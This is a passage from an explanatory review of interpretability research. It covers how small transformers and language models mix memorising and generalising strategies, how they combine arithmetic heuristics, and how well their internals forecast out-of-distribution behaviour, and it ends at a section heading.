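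In the cow example, by contrast, the forecaster could learn almost nothing about how the classifier would treat a beach from how it treated a field. Park and colleagues could learn more from familiar inputs because they knew the exact probabilities each algorithm would give, and small differences between those probabilities add up over many sequences. This advantage depends on having a complete list of algorithms. Their method also fits new weights at every checkpoint, so it can forecast how the current network will behave on new inputs but not what the mixture will be later in training.

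### A formula for the mixture

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced these separate fits with a formula. They borrowed an approach from psychology called rational analysis, which asks what a learner would do if it made the best use of its data within certain limits. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the memorising prediction M and the generalising prediction G:

prediction = w · M + (1 − w) · G, where w = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

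The number η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising. It depends on the number of training steps, N, and on the set of training tasks:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is how much more error the generalising strategy makes on the training tasks. It is nearly always positive, so the first term, the loss term, grows with training. The constant γ sets the scale of the loss term, and α accounts for networks learning less from each further step.

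The complexity term, ΔK, penalises memorising for being the more complicated strategy. To estimate ΔK, the researchers wrote a program for each strategy, compressed it with any data it needed, and measured the compressed size. The memorising program has to store every training task, so it gets longer as tasks are added. The researchers then raised both sizes to a power β, which adjusts for how strongly a transformer favours simple solutions, and subtracted one from the other. Only α, β and γ have to be fitted to the networks' behaviour.

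This invented example uses α = 0.5, a loss term of 2 and a complexity term of 5. The loss term grows with the square root of N, so four times as much training only doubles it. The last column applies the weights to the prompt with 60 red and 40 blue balls.

| Amount of training | Loss term | η | Weight of memorising | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
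| 6.25 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Behaviour shifts fastest near the crossover, where the two strategies have equal weight. A small change in η changes w by about w(1 − w) times as much, a factor of 0.25 at the crossover but only 0.05 in the first row. Raising the loss term from 4 to 6 adds 0.46 to the weight of memorising, while going from 2 to 4 or from 6 to 8 adds only 0.22. Forecasts are therefore most sensitive to errors in η near the crossover, where an error of 1 could move the weight from 0.38 to 0.62, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 at the start.

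This is a blend, but it averages probabilities, whereas the cow classifier added logits. The weight depends only on training, so it is the same for every prompt, unlike in Siegler's models, where the chance of using a strategy varies from problem to problem.

### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to checkpoints from 11 training runs, and repeated the analysis across 72 sets of conditions that varied network width, prompt length and task size. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions for linear regression, which means predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Agreement was 0.92 in a classification task, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. The formula did not use the networks' weights.

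The researchers used 80% of the combinations of training length and number of tasks for fitting and the other 20% for testing. This guards against simple overfitting. But the test combinations came from the same grid as those used for fitting, so predicting them is easier than predicting a longer run or a new kind of task.

A harder test is to predict when a network will cross over from generalising to memorising. Setting η to zero gives

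N* = [ΔK / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, the crossover comes at (5/2)² = 6.25. Suppose adding more training tasks doubles the complexity term to 10 and halves the starting loss term to 1, because the two strategies now give more similar answers. The crossover then comes at (10/1)² = 100, 16 times as late. The crossovers Wurgaft and colleagues observed also came disproportionately later as they added tasks. The formula was least accurate for the two latest crossovers, where the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than it predicted.

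Wider networks memorised more readily, and the fitted β fell as width increased. Park and colleagues had similarly found that when they made their network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many training chains before it would infer pairs from the prompt. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a larger version of a model will use the same strategy as the smaller one, even if both learn from the same data.

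Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings where two strategies, known in advance, explain most of the behaviour. The formula doesn't apply at the start of training, before the network resembles any mixture of the two. They also mostly model behaviour on sequences from the training tasks, and leave OOD evaluation to future work. That is a serious gap for a forecaster, but Park and colleagues successfully predicted performance on new chains, which suggests that it can be closed. Applying the formula to a large language model would be much harder, because nobody can write down everything such a model would predict if it had only memorised its training tasks.

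The "new" tasks in these experiments come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested transformers on tasks from outside the training distribution, using linear regression in ten dimensions. Each task corresponds to a direction in space, and the researchers trained the transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a chosen one. When this angle was less than about 120°, the networks did well only near the training directions, but at larger angles they did well in every direction.

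An ideal statistician who knew that all training tasks lay within the permitted angle would never guess a direction outside it. The transformers did better than this statistician would on the excluded tasks, so a forecast based on the statistician would have underestimated their performance. But in ten dimensions, directions within 120° of a given one make up about 94% of all directions, so the networks had to train on tasks covering nearly all directions before they could handle the rest.

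### Strategies that share parts

The formula treats the strategies as rivals. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that one strategy can also help another develop. They trained two-layer transformers to label an image of a handwritten character after two labelled images, one of which always showed the same character. Each of the 12,800 characters kept its label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the matching image in the prompt or recall the character's label from training.

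Researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to test whether the networks would follow the prompt or give the label they had learned. The networks followed the prompt early in training and gave the learned label later. The balance shifted gradually, between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

The later strategy, however, was a hybrid of memory and copying. The networks used memory to choose between the labels in the prompt, and they did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing. A forecaster who had listed only pure copying and pure memory would have wrongly expected the networks to name a familiar character even without its label in the prompt.

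Singh and colleagues located the change by swapping layers between checkpoints. They replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the final checkpoint's second layer, and each behaved much as it had before, except those from the initial phase of learning. When they instead fixed the first layer as it was at one point in training, the behaviour stopped changing from that point on. The switch therefore took place in the first layer, while both strategies used the same second layer.

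This sharing helped the copying strategy appear. On data where the labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only copying could work, new networks learned very slowly, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them the finished second layer from an ordinary run.

That layer might have been useful only because the ordinary run had gone through a copying phase. A follow-up experiment tested this using second layers from a network trained only on data that the hybrid strategy, but not copying, could solve. Layers saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences of training still allowed new networks to learn copying, while earlier and later ones did not.

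Singh and colleagues call this mixture of competition and cooperation "strategy coopetition". Because of it, removing the data that support an unwanted strategy can also hinder the wanted one, which may depend on parts that the unwanted one helps to build.

### Sudden changes and slow ones

The weights of the algorithms in Park and colleagues' networks rise and fall during training much as children's strategies do in overlapping waves theory. But the theory's curves show how often a child uses each strategy, while the networks' curves show how much each algorithm contributes to every output. Some of the changes in the networks are also far more abrupt than those the theory describes.

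*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces the circuits behind the four algorithms. The transformers shifted gradually from retrieving chains by single-symbol counts to retrieving them by pairs, but suddenly from using single-symbol counts to inferring pairs from the prompt.

The circuit that infers pairs, called an induction head, has two main parts. One records which symbol came before each position. The other uses these records to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieve the symbol that followed. Neither part is much use alone, so training at first strengthens both only slightly. Once both are moderately strong, each makes the other more useful, and the network's error drops steeply.

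Gibson and colleagues used this explanation to predict when the drop would come. In a simplified form of training, the wait should grow roughly as the sequence length divided by its logarithm, so it should be a little over three times as long for 1,024 symbols as for 256. Experiments confirmed this relationship, but the theory does not cover some of the more sophisticated training methods in common use.

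Chance can also affect which change happens. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks usually went straight to memorising, and with more they usually developed the induction head. Of 64 networks trained at this threshold with different seeds, some developed the head early, while others still had not after 50,000 steps.

A race between the two circuits would explain this, because whichever becomes useful first takes over and leaves the other little training signal. To test the idea, Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold.

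The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives one weight for each combination of training length and number of tasks. Near this threshold, that weight could match the average of many runs but be wrong for each run, as an average would have been for the networks Qin and colleagues trained. Averaging would also make the networks' abrupt switches look gradual, as it did for the ten children who gave up counting in different weeks.

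### Two strategies or one unfinished one?

Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that transient generalisation doesn't require competing circuits. They studied kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features and cannot build new ones. On the linear regression task, the method first learned the average of the training tasks, then approximated the generalising solution, and then began to memorise.

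Their mathematical analysis explains why the network generalises before it memorises. The memorising solution is a sum of terms, and the network learns the simple terms first. These alone come close to the generalising solution, so in this view a network that generalises has only partly learned the memorising one. The more complex terms depend on quirks of the particular training tasks, such as whether extreme values are unusually common, and learning them turns a general solution into one specialised to those tasks.

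Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers by changing the quirks, specifically the tasks' kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are), while keeping the number of training tasks at 256. With ordinary random tasks, the networks generalised and then began to memorise. Reducing the tasks' excess kurtosis to 30% of its initial value delayed memorising, and with no excess kurtosis the networks generalised for the whole run. A complexity penalty based on the number of tasks to store would not explain this delay.

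The two accounts differ on what disabling a component should do. If generalising is unfinished memorising, there may be no separate generalising circuit to disable. But researchers found distinct mechanisms for the two strategies in the handwriting and Markov chain tasks. Turnbull and Simon analysed only linear regression, so each account may be right about its own tasks.

### Whether an early strategy lasts

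*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network's strategy as a developmental stage, and says that further training can dismantle one circuit and replace it with another. The experiments with handwritten characters partly support this. By the end of training, the networks could no longer use new labels supplied in the prompt, whereas a child who has memorized sums can still count when memory fails.

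However, the second layer still had its half of the copying mechanism at the end of training. Combined with a first layer from early in training, it could copy labels from the prompt. A network can therefore stop using a strategy without losing every part of it, but that doesn't make the strategy easy to recover. When Singh and colleagues took a network that had fully learned the hybrid strategy without ever copying, and moved it to data where copying would also work, copying never appeared.

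Changing the training data made copying last. In the original data, the matching image in the prompt was usually a different drawing of the same character. Using the identical drawing made copying easier, and the networks kept doing it. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer, although copying had not completely faded in the comparison network by the end of its run.

A strategy may also last because the network can't store enough to replace it. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), a theoretical study of a model that learns a mixture of topics, concludes that the general strategy will be replaced as the training corpus grows, unless a limit on parameters or training prevents it. Gibson and colleagues estimate that their small transformer reaches such a limit at about 7,000 chains. Below that number, the time it spends generalising grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where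 K is the number of chains. By this rule, this period would last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000.

The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a network will never memorise. A second method, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000. A network trained on 6,000 chains would therefore eventually stop generalising under the first estimate but not under the second, and a checkpoint that generalised perfectly would not show which estimate is right.

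## Heuristics found inside language models and how they combine

Park and colleagues had a complete list of the strategies for their Markov chains, but no such list exists for a language model trained on ordinary text. Researchers look for its strategies by examining what happens inside the model while it answers. Much of this work is on arithmetic, where diagnostic problems are easy to generate and answers are easy to check.

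### The parts of a model and how to test them

A language model divides its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words or short numbers, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. In each layer, attention heads copy information from the lists at earlier positions to those at later ones, while each neuron works on one list at a time. The neuron computes a single number from the list, called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that activation. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a logit for every possible next token.

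Because the neurons' contributions are summed, a researcher can estimate how much each one raises or lowers the logit of a particular answer. To test whether a neuron matters, the researcher can ablate it, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average. Another test is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a component's activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output moves towards the answer to the second input. If it does, the component carries information that the model uses.

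### Many small contributions to one answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods to study how the language model Llama3-8B answers problems such as "226 − 68 =". If they copy an important component's activation into this run from a run on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", 158 should become less probable and 38 more probable. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the model's layers produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers need to work normally for the model to answer correctly.

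Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. On 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another because the answer ends in 8. Both directly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern. A third is active because the second number is between 5 and 25 more than a multiple of 50. Neurons like this one often supply information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

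No single pattern identifies the answer. The range leaves 31 candidates, and the last digit cuts these to 158, 168 and 178. Each neuron adds only a little to the logit of 158, but 158 fits more of the active patterns than other answers do, so it gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, meaning separate heuristics that together produce the answer without a single general algorithm. The model blends heuristics as the cow classifier does, but with hundreds of contributions instead of two.

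To classify the neurons, the researchers listed the problems on which each neuron was most active or, if it favoured particular answers, contributed most to the right one. They counted a neuron as implementing a heuristic if this list overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the heuristic should cover. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic. Most of the heuristics concerned ranges, remainders or digit patterns, and one type detected two equal numbers.

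Two ablation experiments tested whether the heuristics affect the model's answers. In the first, the researchers disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time and retested problems that the model had previously got right. Average accuracy fell to 56–80%, depending on the operation, on problems that matched the heuristic, and to 86–91% on other problems. The model still solved most of the matching problems because each one also matches other heuristics. In the second experiment, disabling neurons from several heuristics that matched a problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not match it.

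The researchers also tracked the heuristics through training, using public checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9B. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain in the final set already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero throughout, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

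This evidence comes from a Pythia model that, even at the end of training, gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. The ablation tests used only problems that each checkpoint had solved. A model that went on to master subtraction might develop differently, as the networks that learned to infer Markov chains did.

### Counting heuristics does not predict errors

Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model's errors occur on problems that match few of its heuristics, by comparing 50 problems that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrongly answered problems matched more heuristic neurons on average, whereas a forecaster who had the full list of heuristics might expect them to match fewer.

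The researchers then added up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the right answer. The total was only slightly lower for problems the model got wrong. Some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern, and others respond but add little to that logit. To predict errors, a forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly each neuron responds to the particular problem, as well as which heuristics the model has.

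Even that total omits the support that heuristics give to wrong answers. If the heuristics add 9 to the logit of 158, the right answer, the model answers correctly when they add 8 to the logit of 168, and wrongly when they add 10. A problem that matches many heuristics may also have many wrong answers that fit most of them. This could explain why the problems the model got wrong matched more heuristics, but the comparison measured only support for the right answer.

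A bag of heuristics can also be very accurate. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examines an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. The network's top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and 1,036 patterns of pieces make some move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect groups of patterns that allow the same move.

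Many of the network's rules are wrong on their own. For example, one rule applies when a player moves to square A4 and the next two squares along the row, B4 and C4, are both occupied. It shifts the network's estimate of who owns B4, C4 and D4, even when the piece on B4 or C4 belongs to the other player. Later layers correct the mistake, so someone who tested this rule alone would predict errors that the network doesn't make.

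Two neurons can detect the same kind of pattern and push the output in opposite directions. Disabling a typical pattern neuron in the middle layers made its move 1.5% less probable on average. In the last layer, disabling one made the move 15% more probable, so those neurons normally suppress legal moves. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities of these moves, since the network learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely.

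### Errors that a simple rule predicts

Researchers can predict errors better when they measure support for the right and wrong answers together. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. For each question, they measured how much more probable one answer was than the other. They then tried to predict this difference from two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger.

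If a model is asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, the number cue favours 110 cm and the unit cue favours 1.2 m, the correct answer. Both cues are the same for 150 cm and 1.2 m, but the correct answer is now 150 cm. A model that used only these cues would therefore get one of the two questions wrong.

The researchers fitted the weights of the cues on 20,000 comparisons and tested them on others. In the main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in preference when the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, while the true ratio of the lengths explained only 2%. The model's preferences in these hard cases were therefore quite predictable, but someone who assumed that it converts both lengths to the same unit would have predicted them badly. The test questions came from the same generator as the fitted ones, so the results show only how well the cues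 predict preferences on new questions of a familiar kind.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose a rule for addition that needs no fitted weights. Most of their models write the answer one digit at a time from the left, so they have to predict any carry into the first digit before writing the digits to its right. Under the proposed rule, the model uses only the next column to predict the carry. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units digits, which the model doesn't use, and it has to guess.

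The researchers tested this on 100 sums of each of several types. These are the results for the first digit:

| Type of sum | Predicted by the rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, such as 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens, such as 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units, such as 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 68% | 94% |
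| Tens add up to 9, no carry, such as 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The rule correctly predicts where errors occur but overestimates how often. A bias toward carrying when unsure can't explain the difference, because a model that ignored the units and guessed "carry" 90% of the time would score about 90% in the third row but 10% in the fourth. Without information about the units, the two scores should total about 100%, but they total between 143% and 174%. The models therefore look further ahead than the rule allows, though not reliably.

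The rule also predicts lower accuracy when there are more numbers to add. With two numbers, the tens digits add up to a number ending in 9 in one case out of ten, so guessing half of these wrong gives 95% accuracy on the first digit. (Baeumel and colleagues give 97.4%, because they count all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely.) With four numbers, the units digits can carry as much as 3, so the first digit has to be guessed when the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, and accuracy falls to 85%. With eight numbers, it falls to 65%. The models' accuracy declined similarly, but was lower than predicted for eight to ten numbers.

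Patching experiments in Gemma-2-9B support the proposed mechanism. Baeumel and colleagues took sums without a carry, such as 347 + 231 = 578, and replaced the activations of neurons associated with the tens digit with activations from sums with a carry, such as 347 + 482 = 829. On average, the probability of the original first digit (here 5) fell by 50 percentage points, and the probability of the next digit up (here 6) rose by 49.

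Knowing that a model will get the first digit of a sum wrong isn't enough to predict the rest of its answer. On 246 + 155 = 401, according to Baeumel and colleagues, models that miss the carry and start with a 3 tend to write 391, which is much closer to the right answer than 301 would be.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimate a sum and work out its last digit. These pathways could also produce 391 for 246 + 155. If the estimate places the sum between 396 and 405, a last digit of 1 leaves only 401. If the estimate is ten too low, the same last digit gives 391. Errors from a bad estimate should therefore be multiples of ten.

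When asked to add 256 and 142, the models that Baeumel and colleagues studied often write 400 instead of 398, getting the last digit wrong. An exact last-digit pathway that worked properly would prevent this, so 400 is a more diagnostic error than 391. The two studies examined different models, and both accounts could be right.

Anthropic's method also adds uncertainty. *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to imitate them, then traces the steps through this replacement. A pathway in the replacement may differ from what the original model does, particularly on inputs where the imitation is poor.

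### A blend with measured weights

The most precise measurement of a blend in a language model comes from a simple memory task. Given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", a model has to find the right pair and answer "tea". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three ways in which models do this:

- The positional mechanism stores where the pair is in the list, here fourth, and retrieves the item at that place.
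- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question, "Tim", and retrieves whatever belongs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, "tea", and follows it.

Models need the third mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", a model can copy "Tim" forward to the position of "tea" but can't copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim". The lexical mechanism therefore can't be used to answer "Who loves tea?"

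All three normally point to the same word, so you can't tell from ordinary questions which one the model uses. To separate them, the researchers wrote a second text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the model's internal state at the end of this question into its run on the original text, just before it retrieved the answer. Each mechanism then gives a different answer. Position gives jam, because Ann's pair was second in the new text and jam is the second item in the original. Ann's name gives ale, her item in the original. The pointer gives pie, the answer to the new question.

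The researchers predicted the logit of each item i with a sum of three terms:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the three w's are the mechanisms' weights. 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support a single item. The positional term is a bell curve N centred on i_P, so it also supports neighbouring items. Its width σ depends on the place in the list. The lexical weight also varies with i_L, and the reflexive weight with i_R.

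In the patched example, i_P = 2, i_L = 1 and i_R = 3. The table shows the result for two widths of the bell curve, with invented weights of 5 for position, 2 for the lexical mechanism and 1 for the reflexive one.

| Item | Support besides position | Probability if σ = 1 | Probability if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ale | Lexical, 2 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Jam | None | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Pie | Reflexive, 1 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
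| Tea | None | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With the same weights, the model most often answers "ale" when the curve is wide and "jam" when it is narrow. The wide curve spreads much of the positional support for jam to ale and pie, which also have other support.

In real models, the curve is narrow at the start of the list, widens in the middle and narrows again near the end. In lists of 20 pairs or groups, position alone determined the answer at either end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. Models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, and on the reflexive one when it came first.

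The equation was fitted to one model, Gemma-2-2B, using 8,000 combinations of the three places, with some kept for testing. Its predicted probabilities scored 0.95 on average for similarity to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. An equation based on the earlier view, that models use only an exact position, scored 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50). Keeping all three mechanisms but making position exact gave 0.85, so the width of the bell curve matters as well as which mechanisms are included. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar results, and patching revealed the same three mechanisms in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters.

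Gur-Arieh and colleagues also measured how the mechanisms combine, which makes their result stronger than a list of heuristics. But they averaged 150 runs for each combination, so the score doesn't show how well the equation would predict a single answer. The equation also leaves out some interactions. For example, when the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby places, the lexical contribution becomes stronger and the positional one weaker. A simple sum can't represent this, although leaving it out evidently reduces average accuracy only slightly.

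Inserting irrelevant sentences between the pairs, such as "this is a known fact", left the mixture much the same until the text was about ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one slightly stronger but less precise. By 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no information about position in the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

A forecaster who had measured the weights on short texts would therefore predict long ones badly, even if the facts and questions were the same. They would probably overestimate the model's accuracy in the early middle of the list, where positional information is vaguer and the lexical mechanism compensates less well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

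### Different accounts for different inputs

If a network switches between methods instead of blending them, no single description of its computation is correct for every input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed a way to describe such a network in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and examined what it had computed by a given layer.

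The network may have already added the first two numbers by a given layer. Researchers can test this on 2 + 3 + 4 by replacing the part of the layer's activity that should hold the sum 5 with the same part from a run on 5 + 1 + 7, which should hold 6. If this account is right, the network will answer 6 + 4 = 10. Each such account is a causal model, which describes the steps of a computation and predicts what happens when someone changes one of them.

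In the middle layers, none of the accounts that specified intermediate steps was right for all pairs of inputs. The researchers therefore combined several, assigning each to a different set of inputs. In their illustration, the network switches between methods depending on the size of the first number. If that number is 3 or less, the network adds the first two numbers first. If it is from 4 to 6, the network adds the last two first, and if it is above 6, the network adds all three at once.

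There is a trade-off between how many inputs an account covers and how accurate it is. The trivial account, that the network somehow arrives at the sum, is always true but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues measure coverage as the share of inputs assigned to a more specific account, and accuracy as the share of patching experiments it predicts correctly. They set a minimum accuracy, then assign as many inputs as they can to specific accounts and leave the rest to the trivial one.

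The second task had only 64 inputs, each a short formula in logic. At a required accuracy of 100%, individual accounts covered at most half of the inputs, but combinations covered 75% or 88%. At a required accuracy of 80%, a single account could cover every input, so combining accounts gave no advantage. A claim to have explained a network's behaviour on all inputs therefore means little unless it states the required accuracy.

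This method is better suited to explaining a network than to forecasting what it will do. It sorts inputs by testing them in pairs, which is possible with 64 formulas or 1,000 sums. The sorted list doesn't show which account applies to a new input, such as a sum that includes 15. The forecaster would have to find a feature that separates the groups, such as the size of the first number, and hope that it still separates them outside the tested range.

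If an account correctly predicts the results of 70% of patching experiments, the network may follow it completely on some inputs, or follow it partly on all of them and change its answer only when the other contributions are weak. Partial accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network switches between heuristics. The study's results show a gradual transition across layers, which fits either explanation.

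### Many heuristics or one algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for heuristics defined by people. These include ranges of several lengths, remainders after division by eleven different numbers, and patterns of digits. With so many to choose from, some neurons may fit a heuristic well even if it isn't the best description of what they do. The ablation results don't fully rule this out, because disabling neurons that are active on certain problems should hurt performance most on those problems whether the neurons are independent heuristics or parts of a single procedure.

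A reader commenting on the Othello study pointed out that computer chips can add numbers by carrying out many simple logical operations at the same time. Someone who examined these operations one by one would see only local rules, although together they add correctly. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. If so, the rules may amount to an algorithm that runs in parallel.

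A transformer's limited depth favors heuristics over long step-by-step algorithms. The obvious way to follow an Othello game is to update the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. The study can't rule out that the network also learned a compact algorithm, but it considers a bag of heuristics more likely.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that neurons of this kind can form an algorithm. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model Nikankin and colleagues studied, questions such as which month is six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

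The neurons fall into groups that each compute the sum's remainder after division by a different number, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100. For 6 + 8, these remainders are 0, 4, 4 and 14. The remainder after division by 100 would be enough to identify 14, but the model represents it imprecisely, and the others help rule out neighbours such as 13 and 15. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, probability shifted to neighbouring answers.

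Disabling all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Viewed alone, a neuron that tracks the remainder after division by 10 looks just like the heuristic "the answer ends in 8". *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) had already proposed that models add by manipulating repeating representations of this sort. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models have such features but regard them as only part of a larger collection.

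The two descriptions lead to different forecasts about months. If the model uses one shared procedure, a fault in adding 6 and 8 should also affect questions about August, whereas a list of heuristics for sums written in digits gives no basis for a forecast. The shared procedure also helps to locate errors. When the model answered months questions wrongly, such as the one about twenty months after October, patching its internal state into an ordinary addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert a number like 30 into a month.

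A description of how a model works can be useful for forecasting even if the algorithm it describes is incorrect. The one-digit lookahead rule can be stated in one sentence and gives wrong answers, but it predicts which sums models will struggle with, including sums of more numbers than anyone has tested. Thousands of labelled neurons are harder to forecast from because someone has to know how each one will respond to the new problem.

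Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, so it is still unclear how far the shared procedure extends. Their results don't show, for example, what the model does when asked for the month four months before July. The procedure may not extend to subtraction, since the most important neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama3-8B only partly overlap.

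## Forecasts made from a model's internals

Most studies of arithmetic neurons explain answers that a model has already given. A stricter test is to examine a model's internals on familiar inputs and then predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues ran this test on small networks whose possible rules they mostly knew in advance. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on a language model and came to a different view of which internal signals to trust for forecasting.

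### Two rules for bracket strings

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to strings of up to 40 brackets. Under the counting rule, the answer is yes if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string passes both rules or fails both.

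Counting and nesting give different answers for the string `())(`. It has two opening and two closing brackets, so the answer by counting is yes. The answer by nesting is no, because the first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening one.

| String | Opening minus closing, after each bracket | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
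| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | No | No | Yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | Yes | No | No |

The top two strings are like those in training, and the bottom two are like those in the OOD test. The last column shows a heuristic the researchers had not planned for, which is to answer yes whenever the string starts with an opening bracket.

All 1,000 out-of-distribution strings pass the counting rule and fail the nesting rule, so a network's share of "no" answers shows how closely it follows the nesting rule. Every network got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but their answers on the out-of-distribution strings formed three clusters. Networks in one cluster nearly always answered yes, as the counting rule requires, and those in another mostly answered no. The 18 networks in the third cluster answered no to the strings that start with a closing bracket,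 which make up about 55% of the set.

The networks do not fall neatly into these clusters. Sixty-six followed the counting rule on every OOD string, but only three followed the nesting rule on every one. Of the 180 networks with two or three layers, about 130 answered no to between 10% and 90% of the strings. A forecast that a network "follows nesting" therefore often means only that it will usually do so.

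Training settings strongly affected the outcome. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned nesting, and two-layer networks tended more towards nesting than three-layer ones. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, favoured counting in networks with one or three layers but nesting in those with two, so it didn't consistently favour one rule as the simpler one. Changing only a seed could shift a network's share of "no" answers by more than 90 percentage points.

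### A heuristic that shows only on unfamiliar strings

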